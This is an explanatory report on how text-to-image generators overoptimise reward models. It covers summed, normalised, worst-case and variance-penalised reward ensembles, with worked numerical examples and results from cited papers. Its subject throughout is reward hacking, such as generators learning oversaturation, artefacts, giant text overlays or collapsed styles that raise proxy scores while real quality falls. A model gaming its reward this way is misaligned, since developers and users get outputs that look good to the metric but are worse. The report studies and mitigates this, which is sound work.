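# Combining and Normalising Rewards to Limit Reward Hacking in Image Generators

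## What are image reward models, and how does optimising them go wrong?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on captioned images, and many then train it further so that people will like its output better. People are too slow and expensive to judge every image during this further training, so developers use a reward model, a network that scores an image, usually together with its prompt, to predict human judgement. Training on these scores improves the pictures up to a point, after which the scores keep rising while the pictures get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. One group of remedies changes the reward, either by using several scores instead of one or by correcting a score by comparing it with other scores.

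Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, which both start from random noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the flow version. During training, the developer mixes a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $x_1 - x_0$. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and moves it in small steps against the predicted direction until an image remains. *OP-GRPO* (2026) describes this process as solving a differential equation with a simple numerical solver. A diffusion model also learns to undo added noise, but its sampler usually adds a little new noise at each step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model used in several experiments below, takes 40 steps by default.

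### The rewards

Many of the rewards derive from CLIP, a text encoder and an image encoder trained together on captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector. It measures how well the two match and uses no human preference data. BLIP, another vision-language model, can be used in the same way.

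Preference rewards start from such a network and continue its training on human choices. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took BLIP and trained it on 136,892 comparisons that hired annotators had made over 8,878 prompts. For each pair of images the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_i) - f(T, x_j)\big),$$

where $T$ is the prompt, $x_i$ the image that the annotator ranked higher, $f$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only the difference between two images for the same prompt enters this loss, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary. Numerical ranges also differ widely from one reward model to the next, which becomes a nuisance as soon as anyone tries to add them.

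PickScore is a version of CLIP-H, a large CLIP model, fine-tuned on 583,747 examples of people choosing between two images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these examples for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web app where people typed their own prompts. As in CLIP, the score is the inner product of a text vector and an image vector, multiplied by a learned constant. HPS, the Human Preference Score, is built similarly. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes a CLIP model fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images. The aesthetic predictor is a small feed-forward network that takes CLIP features and rates how attractive an image is. Because all three build on CLIP, they may share errors.

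Human preferences are noisy, and even before anyone optimises against it, a good reward model gets something like a third of image pairs wrong. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, with half marks where either the model or the user called a tie, Kirstain and colleagues measured 70.5% agreement with users for PickScore, 66.7% for HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 60.8% for plain CLIP-H. The aesthetic predictor got 56.8%, the same as random guessing. Human experts reached only 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind when writing the prompts. PickScore also had the advantage of training on data from the same app. On their own test set, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, about as often as two of their annotators agreed with each other.

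Other rewards check one property by rule. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues run an object detector over the image and compute $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. The detection pipeline comes from GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours and positions. Grounding DINO is another detector in common use as a reward. Text-recognition rewards (OCR, for optical character recognition) read the lettering in the image and compare it with the lettering the prompt asked for:

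$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right).$$

Here $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A shop sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75.

The newest reward models are built on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, group these reward models by how they produce a score. UnifiedReward writes the score directly as a number. VQAScore and ORM (a fine-tuned "outcome reward model") use the probability the model assigns to a particular answer to a question about the image.

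### Four ways to use a reward

Best-of-n selection generates $n$ images for a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the generator. It can help a good deal. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, raters preferred PickScore's selections to those of the aesthetic predictor 85.1% of the time. But selection can also go wrong, even though it involves no training. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, selected from pools of 16, 64 and 256 images. When BLIP-2, a successor of BLIP, scored the images, the selected image got worse as the pool grew. A larger pool offers more chances to find an image that the scorer overrates.

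Policy-gradient training changes the generator's weights. It treats each denoising step as an action, gives a reward only when the image is finished, and then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. Kim and colleagues use one such method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation). The reward can be any function that returns a number, because the training does not require knowing how the score depends on individual pixels.

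Group-relative training, usually under the name GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a policy-gradient method with a particular yardstick. The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and each image gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the two images above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probabilities. The group mean replaces the separate value network that older methods train to predict the expected reward, which saves memory. When all the images in a group score almost alike, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences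 that may be noise.

The method needs random variation to learn from, but a flow model's sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is set. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at each step, with a correction term that keeps the overall distribution of images the same at every stage. They also found that 10 steps per image are enough during training, compared with the 40 used normally.

A neural reward model is differentiable, so a program can backpropagate through it to compute how each weight of the generator should change to raise the score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the main alternative to policy gradients. In ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced, denoising has 40 steps, and the generator runs without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40. It then predicts the finished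 image from there, and the gradient of the ImageReward score flows back through that last prediction. Always using the final step made training unstable. An edit distance or an object count has no such gradient, so OCR and counting rewards need one of the other methods. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the reward's gradient makes hacking easier.

The usual restraint on training is the KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the original model but slows learning.

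### Proxy, gold and overoptimisation

The terms for this failure come from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimisation, but collecting human labels for every point would have been too expensive. They replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one small reward model at a time and scored the results with both that model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

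The small model's score is the proxy reward, the score that training or selection actually optimises. The large model's score is the gold objective, the thing the proxy stands for; with images that is usually human judgement, measured by people or by a trusted substitute. In the experiment the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. That is overoptimisation, and the difference between the improvement the proxy reports and the improvement in the gold objective is the proxy–gold gap. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two simple curves, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

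$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The $\beta$ in these curves is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the decline more gradual. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and reports its own scaling law, which fits closely.

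Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to outputs unlike anything the reward model trained on, where a pattern that used to indicate quality, such as a long answer, no longer does. Random error alone would not cause a fall in the case they work through, where the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, $\operatorname{Var}(X)/(\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z))$ points of gold, which is less than one point but still a gain. Averaging several reward models reliably shrinks independent noise, but it removes the more damaging errors on unfamiliar outputs only if the models do not all make them on the same outputs. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

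*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the damage can be for an image generator. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on the OCR reward alone, without a KL penalty, and scored the result with several held-out metrics (ones not used in training).

| Score | Before | After training on OCR alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (the proxy) | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 |
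| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.07 | 4.67 |
| CLIP score | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 |

The lettering got much better, but everything else got worse. The HPSv3 score fell, though HPSv3, a later model in the HPS line, is itself a reward model, so the drop is only indirect evidence of how people would judge the images. The other metrics also got worse, although several of them rely on CLIP and so are not independent evidence. The sample images are clearer evidence, with noise, blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects similar symptoms from across the field, including oversaturated colours, fine grid patterns, duplicated objects, and giant text overlays where the reward was for legible text.

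A KL penalty helps in such cases. Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of He and colleagues, trained on the same text task with and without the penalty. Text accuracy was similar, at 0.92 with the penalty and 0.93 without it, but image quality as rated by DeQA, a vision-language judge, fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without the penalty and only to 4.06 with it. When they trained on PickScore instead, the quality metrics held up even without the penalty, but the images collapsed into a single style, so that different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented that too, though training took longer and some prompts still produced hacked images. Gao and colleagues had found the penalty no better than stopping training early, a result they thought might depend on their settings, but Liu and colleagues report that the two are not equivalent for images. The penalty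 limits how far the generator can drift towards the reward's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them.

### Two things that share the name "ensemble"

The OCR reward in He and colleagues' experiment correctly measured an improvement in the text, but it measured nothing else. Kim and colleagues' selection test had a different fault. BLIP-2 was supposed to measure how well the image matched the prompt, and it measured this badly. Adding more rewards could help with either fault, for different reasons, but papers often use the same word for both.

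In this report, a reward ensemble is several reward models that estimate the same quantity, combined into one score. For example, Kim and colleagues combine ImageReward and PickScore to judge whether an image fits its prompt. Multi-reward training uses several rewards that measure different qualities. Hong and colleagues train a generator on HPS and Grounding DINO and call the pair an ensemble, but this is multi-reward training, because HPS rates general appeal while Grounding DINO checks whether the right objects are present. The distinction is sometimes unclear. PickScore, for instance, responds to both prompt match and looks, so it partly overlaps with a purely aesthetic score.

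Disagreement between reward models means different things depending on whether they estimate the same quantity. If they do, and one gives an image a much higher score than the other, at least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to be cautious about that image. But if one reward rates beauty and another counts dogs, a beautiful picture of four dogs for the prompt "two dogs" should score high on the first and low on the second, and neither score is wrong. The developer then has to decide how much beauty is worth relative to a correct count, and more accurate scores won't settle that.

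The remedies that change the reward fall into three families. Combining turns several scores into one number, by taking a weighted sum, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores disagree. Selecting keeps the scores separate and uses them to choose which images the generator learns from, such as those for which no other image in the batch scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Normalising can work with a single reward model. It compares an image's score for "two dogs" with the same image's scores for contrasting prompts such as "three dogs", so that an image that would score well under any of these prompts earns little reward.

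## What happens when several reward scores are added into one?

The commonest way to train on several rewards is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R(x, c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(x, c).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is the prompt and $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. The result is a single number, so best-of-n selection and GRPO can use it without change. If every reward is differentiable, so is the sum. A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights.

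### The problem of scale

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, and HPS and ImageReward score them as in the table below. Standardising a score means subtracting the mean of that model's four scores and dividing by their standard deviation. All figures are rounded.

| Image | HPS | ImageReward | Raw sum | HPS, standardised | ImageReward, standardised | Sum of standardised scores |
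|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 1.2 | 1.46 | −1.34 | 1.18 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.68 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.62 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.32 | −0.4 | −0.08 | 1.34 | −1.52 | −0.18 |

The raw sum ranks the images A, C, B, D, the same order as ImageReward alone, even though A has the lowest HPS of the four. When the two rewards disagree, the sum almost always follows ImageReward, because the ImageReward scores have a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.022 for HPS. After standardisation, C ranks first, and it is the only image above average on both rewards.

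A reward's influence on the sum depends on how widely its scores vary, not on how large they are. Adding 100 to every ImageReward score would not change how any two images compare, but doubling every score would double ImageReward's influence. Equal weights therefore give rewards equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

Developers can correct the scale by hand by changing the weights. If ImageReward keeps a weight of 1 in the example, C overtakes A once the weight on HPS passes 10, and D overtakes C once it passes 60. Between those weights C wins, as it does with standardising. But this range would be different for another prompt, and it also shifts during training, because a reward varies less between images once the generator has nearly maximised it.

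*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced the backpropagation method DRaFT, used hand-set weights in one of its longer training runs, with 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic predictor. These weights adjust for the scores' different scales as well as setting priorities. An extra point from the aesthetic predictor adds 0.05 to the sum, the same as a rise of 0.025 in HPSv2.

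Another approach is to map every reward to the range from 0 to 1 and take the average. This is easy, but it gives the rewards equal influence only if their scores spread across the whole range. The HPS scores in the table already lie between 0 and 1, and they still have almost no effect on the raw sum.

Ranks avoid the problem because they don't depend on the scores' units. One can replace each score with a win rate, the share of the other images in the group that the image beats. In the example, HPS gives A, B, C and D win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, while ImageReward gives them 1, 1/3, 2/3 and 0. C again has the highest total. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a huge one, so when a reward correctly detects a ruined image, the win rate doesn't show how bad the image is.

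*PromptRL* (2026) avoids adding rewards together by tagging each training prompt with only one of three rewards (GenEval, PickScore or OCR) and normalising scores within each reward's category. This removes the need for weights, and the paper reports strong results on all three objectives. But an image made for an OCR prompt gets no score for its looks, so one reward can't act as a check on another for the same image.

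### Adding first or normalising first

GRPO standardises rewards when it computes advantages, but this does not correct for differences in scale between rewards if the developer adds them first. Standardising the raw sums in the table gives A, B, C and D advantages of about 1.17, −0.19, 0.54 and −1.52, nearly the same as the standardised ImageReward scores, so training would push hardest towards A. If the developer standardises each reward before adding them, training would push hardest towards C and slightly away from A.

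Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend normalising first. (GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation.) For image or answer $i$ in a group, they compute

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(R_{k,1}, \dots, R_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{k,1}, \dots, R_{k,G})},$$

and then standardise these totals over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

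The GDPO paper's main argument is that adding rewards can lose information even when their scales match. For example, with two pass-or-fail rewards, two answers might earn totals of 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. Standardising the totals gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the better answer in the second group passed both tests. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. Another example in the paper doesn't work. It claims that GDPO can distinguish between three answers that each pass one test, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets zero.

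The experiments used language models, not image generators. On a tool-calling task, averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with the summed reward, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with the summed reward. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with the summed reward, but it had scored 29.8% before this training, which also rewarded short answers. The summed reward did slightly better in a few of the other comparisons. Without the division by the standard deviation, accuracy on the tool-calling task stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, but the model's score for correct format was 0%.

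*Two is better than one* (2026) tested the order of adding and normalising on language models too, using rewards with different numerical ranges. Adding the rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy, and one reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the same step for images in *Multi-GRPO*, a month before GDPO. They wanted a generator to render text accurately, in the right colour and in a good-looking picture, but found that a reward with a large variance could dominate a raw sum. They therefore normalised each reward separately, and report steadier training and a better balance between the objectives. Their full method also changes how training credits the early denoising steps, so its overall gains don't all come from the normalisation. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image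 generators. The most careful comparisons of normalising before and after summing are still on language models.

Adding first has a further weakness when rewards conflict. As *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains, negative covariance between rewards can shrink the standard deviation of their sum towards zero:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1 + R_2) = \operatorname{Var}(R_1) + \operatorname{Var}(R_2) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_1, R_2).$$

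Suppose one reward gives four images 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8, 0.61, 0.4 and 0.2. The sums are 1, 1.01, 1 and 1. Because their standard deviation is tiny, standardising these sums turns the 0.01 difference into an advantage of 1.73 for the second image and −0.58 for each of the others. If each reward is standardised before adding, all four totals lie within 0.04 of zero, which reflects how little the images differ in combined reward.

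### When all the images score almost alike

The same magnification can happen with a single reward. If HPS gives four images 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, they get the same advantages as a group scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, even though the differences in the first group may only reflect noise or a slight bias towards strong colours.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They show that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a given difference in score, the groups whose scores vary least, which offer the least to learn from, can therefore produce the largest updates. In their experiments on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures and training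 on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones.

The paper instead uses win rates as the reward. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. These rewards spread out between 0 and 1 even when the images are close in quality. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how well images follow 600 prompts. On this benchmark, the method scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward and 61.3 for the original model. Its sample images didn't show the oversaturation or darkening.

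The explanation is less convincing than the results. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same overall spread of advantages, whatever the reward, so a group of equally good images still produces large advantages when win rates replace scores. Win rates can improve the order of the images, since it's often easier to say which of two similar pictures is better than to score each one accurately. The judge was also a different model from the baselines' scorers and was trained to reason before it answers, so some of the gain may come from a better judge.

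The damage from the small denominator also depends on the code. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group of near-identical scores therefore gets advantages near zero, as it should, unless the scores across the entire batch are close together.

GDPO can also amplify noise, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group. A reward that barely varies is scaled up to match one that varies a lot, so noise that would have stayed small in a raw sum becomes large. Normalising first therefore handles mismatched scales well, but it needs a safeguard, such as a minimum denominator, for rewards with no meaningful differences within a group.

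### From Promptist to current systems

An early example of a summed reward is Promptist, a system that rewrites prompts and leaves the image generator unchanged. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model to turn a plain request into one that Stable Diffusion would illustrate more attractively, typically by adding phrases like "digital painting" or "highly detailed". The reward was

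$$R = \big(\text{aesthetic score after} - \text{aesthetic score before}\big) + \min(20\, s_{\text{CLIP}} - 5.6,\; 0),$$

minus a KL penalty. Here $s_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the similarity between the new image and the user's original prompt. The second term is negative below a similarity of 0.28 and zero from there on. A CLIP score above 0.28 earns nothing extra, so the rewriter has no reason to exploit CLIP beyond that point. The aesthetic term has no ceiling.

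A year later, DRaFT used a weighted sum of rewards to adjust the generator's weights. *ReNO* (2024) left those weights fixed and optimised the starting noise instead. For each new image, the program computes how to change the noise to raise the combined reward, makes a small change and repeats the process. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) reports that this takes about 50 rounds and lets a one-step generator match multi-step systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 on two benchmarks of prompt-following. Any damage is confined to the image being made, but each image takes much more computation.

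ReNO combines HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP score. All except ImageReward use the same kind of CLIP network, a ViT-H/14, so those three scores may share errors.

Not every later system adds rewards. *DiT-Air* (2025) fine-tuned on HPSv2 alone, found that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, and stopped training early in response. Reports on models that do combine rewards often give few details of the mixture. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used an aesthetic reward and a text-image alignment reward under Flow-GRPO to train *JoyAI-Image*, a model for understanding, generating and editing images. They report that the combination improved both looks and prompt-following, but their account of this stage gives neither the weights nor a comparison with either reward alone.

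*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) trains on HPSv2 and UnifiedReward for image quality and an OCR reward for lettering. It scales all three rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and averages them. Since two of the three rate quality, an equal average gives quality twice the nominal weight of lettering. A KL term with a coefficient of 0.01 also restrains training.

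The fullest recent account is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which combines three rewards. The first is a preference reward trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from different models. For the second, a vision-language model uses a checklist to measure the share of the prompt's requirements that the image meets. The third uses another checklist to look for unwanted additions. It applies only to prompts that a classifier has labelled strict, because looser prompts leave room for additions, such as an extra flower in an Impressionist country road. Ban and colleagues standardise each reward over the batch, as in GDPO, and give all three a weight of 1. They report that a naive weighted average worked less well.

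In blind votes on Arena, the training raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 points, with margins of error of 13 to 14 points. It raised Ideogram-4 from 1,204 to 1,224, with a margin of 13 on the second figure. Human votes are better evidence than another reward model's score. But the method also averages several trained models and checks for known exploits, so we can't tell from the votes how much the normalisation contributed.

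### How far a sum can limit hacking

The argument for adding rewards together to limit hacking is that an exploit that raises one score will usually lower others. For example, if stronger colours raised an image's HPS by 0.5 standard deviations and lowered its CLIP score by 0.8, training on HPS alone would reward the change. With equal weights on the two standardised scores, the total would fall by 0.3, so training would discourage it.

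The protection fails when the gain is large enough. If a more extreme version raises HPS by 2 and still lowers CLIP score by only 0.8, the sum rises by 1.2 and the generator learns it. In general, an exploit of reward 1 pays whenever

$$w_1\,\Delta R_1 > \sum_{k=2}^{K} w_k L_k,$$

where $\Delta R_1$ is the gain on that reward and $L_k$ the loss on reward $k$. If no other reward registers the exploit, the right-hand side is zero and any gain will do. Averaging over four rewards would shrink a gain of 1 to 0.25, which sounds helpful. But if the other three rewards score all the images in the group alike, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the exploit to full strength.

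*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training a generator on CLIP score alone for 400 steps. CLIP score rose by 7.3% from 0.29, a gain of about 0.021, while HPS fell by 2.8% from 0.26, a loss of about 0.007. An unweighted sum of the two would have risen by 0.014, ranking the trained generator higher despite its lower HPS. HPS would have needed roughly three times the weight of CLIP for the sum to fall. Training on the sum from the start might have raised both scores. Ba and colleagues accept that combined rewards "partially suppress" hacking, but they say tuning the weights takes a lot of resources and object to using one global target for prompts with different attainable scores.

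Promptist shows a similar trade-off. On prompts from real users, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 while CLIP similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The reward formula counted the drop in similarity as a loss of about 0.4, which the aesthetic gain of 0.79 outweighed. Hao and colleagues considered images with a similarity of 0.26 relevant enough, and human raters preferred the results to those of hand-written prompts. A weighted sum always allows a gain in one score to offset a loss in another. Whether this counts as hacking depends on whether the developer would have accepted the loss.

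Conflicts between rewards can be common. In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to put readable text into pictures and found conflicting reward signals in 50 of 100 training samples, with text accuracy and CLIP score among the conflicting rewards. They attribute the instability of this training to the weighted sum. When two rewards conflict on a sample, the sum follows whichever has the larger weighted difference.

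Wang, Li and colleagues tested a sum directly, by training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone and on HPSv2 plus CLIP score.

| Score | Original model | HPSv2 alone | HPSv2 + CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 | 61.81 |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.90 | 75.20 | 84.92 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.61 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
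| Aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.25 |

Adding CLIP score restored the ability to follow prompts and brought back the requested styles. It did not remove the oversaturation, though the researchers say it reduced the hacking somewhat. The remaining oversaturation is unsurprising, since CLIP score measures whether the picture fits the words and has no obvious reason to fall when the colours become too strong.

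The lower half of the table is more worrying because all four held-out quality scores are higher on average for the model trained on HPSv2 alone than for the original, even though its pictures tend to be oversaturated. Averages can hide individual failures, and some images may really have improved. Still, if the developers had added any of these four rewards to the sum, they could not have detected the oversaturation from that reward's average.

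Some developers change the sum so that a high score on one reward can't always make up for a low score on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that their language models tended to maximise the easier reward whatever the weights. Cutting the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the answers ran too long. Making the easier reward depend on the harder one worked better, so that a short answer was rewarded only if it was also correct. On AIME, this raised the accuracy of a model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Developers could apply the same rule to an image generator by rewarding beauty only when the picture contains the right number of dogs.

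Ban and colleagues use a veto. They had found that training on either PickScore or their own preference model alone kept raising the score after image quality had begun to fall, so even 5 million votes did not make the reward safe to optimise by itself. They then wrote detectors for the exploits they had seen, such as garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photorealism in response to a request for a cartoon. If $z$ is an image's standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

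$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

An image with a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0 if a detector flags it. If the detector subtracted a penalty of 1 instead, the image would keep a score of 0.5 and the exploit would still be rewarded. A flagged image whose score is already negative keeps that score. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus, which weakens the incentive to learn tricks that satisfy the detector. The veto can only catch exploits that the developers have already noticed and described.

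## Can the lowest score, or a penalty for disagreement, stop exploitation?

A weighted sum stops protecting the generator once an exploit raises one reward by more than it lowers the others. A more cautious method uses the worst-case reward, which is the lowest score from any member of an ensemble, so a very high score from one model can't make up for a low score from another. Another cautious method subtracts a disagreement penalty from the average score, and the penalty grows as the members' scores get further apart.

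Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both on language models. For an ensemble of $k$ reward models scoring an image $x$ for a prompt $c$, the formulas are

$$R_{\min}(x,c) = \min_i R_i(x,c), \qquad R_{\text{pen}}(x,c) = \bar R(x,c) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,c) - \bar R(x,c)\big)^2.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score, and $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the scores. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Kim and colleagues also use a variance penalty as one part of their confidence-aware reward for image generators.

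### A worked example

Suppose two reward models estimate how well an image fits its prompt, and their scores are standardised. Of three images, one exploits no flaw in either model, another exploits a flaw in the first model, and the third exploits a flaw that both models have.

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
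| Exploits model 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 6.25 | 0.88 |
| Exploits both | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.74 |

The image that exploits model 1 beats the honest one when images are ranked by their mean score, but comes last when they are ranked by their lowest score. The disagreement penalty puts it below the honest image when $1.5 - 6.25\lambda < 1$, which is true for any $\lambda$ above 0.08.

The image that exploits both models ranks first in all three cases. Its scores are only half a point apart, so there is almost no disagreement to penalise. $\lambda$ would have to exceed 28 to rank it below the honest image. At that setting, an image scoring 1.5 and 1 would get −0.5, far below an image scoring 1 and 1.

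With two models, the lowest score equals the mean minus half the gap between the scores. Half the gap is also the standard deviation, and the variance is the square of that, so a variance penalty grows much faster as the gap widens. The penalised score can therefore fall even when one model's score rises. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, an image scoring 3 and 1 gets a penalised score of 1.5, but an image scoring 5 and 1 gets only 1, although the lowest score is 1 for both.

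Both methods depend on how the scores are scaled. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but only doubles the mean, so the $\lambda$ needed to reject the one-model exploit drops from 0.08 to 0.04. Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the rewards share a scale. In the earlier example with four images, the lower of the raw HPS and ImageReward scores would be the HPS score for A, B and C, just because HPS gives smaller numbers.

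### What the language-model experiments found

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human annotators. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, and their proxy models have between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

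The first test was best-of-n selection, in which proxy reward models with 44 million parameters chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation. The plain mean led to it with noisy labels but not with clean ones, so part of the benefit comes from having several models.

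Training the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO, was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

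With noisy labels, training on the mean increased the variance between the members' scores about 2.5 times, which suggests that the language model was moving towards answers that some members overrated. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance rose by only about 20%. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little.

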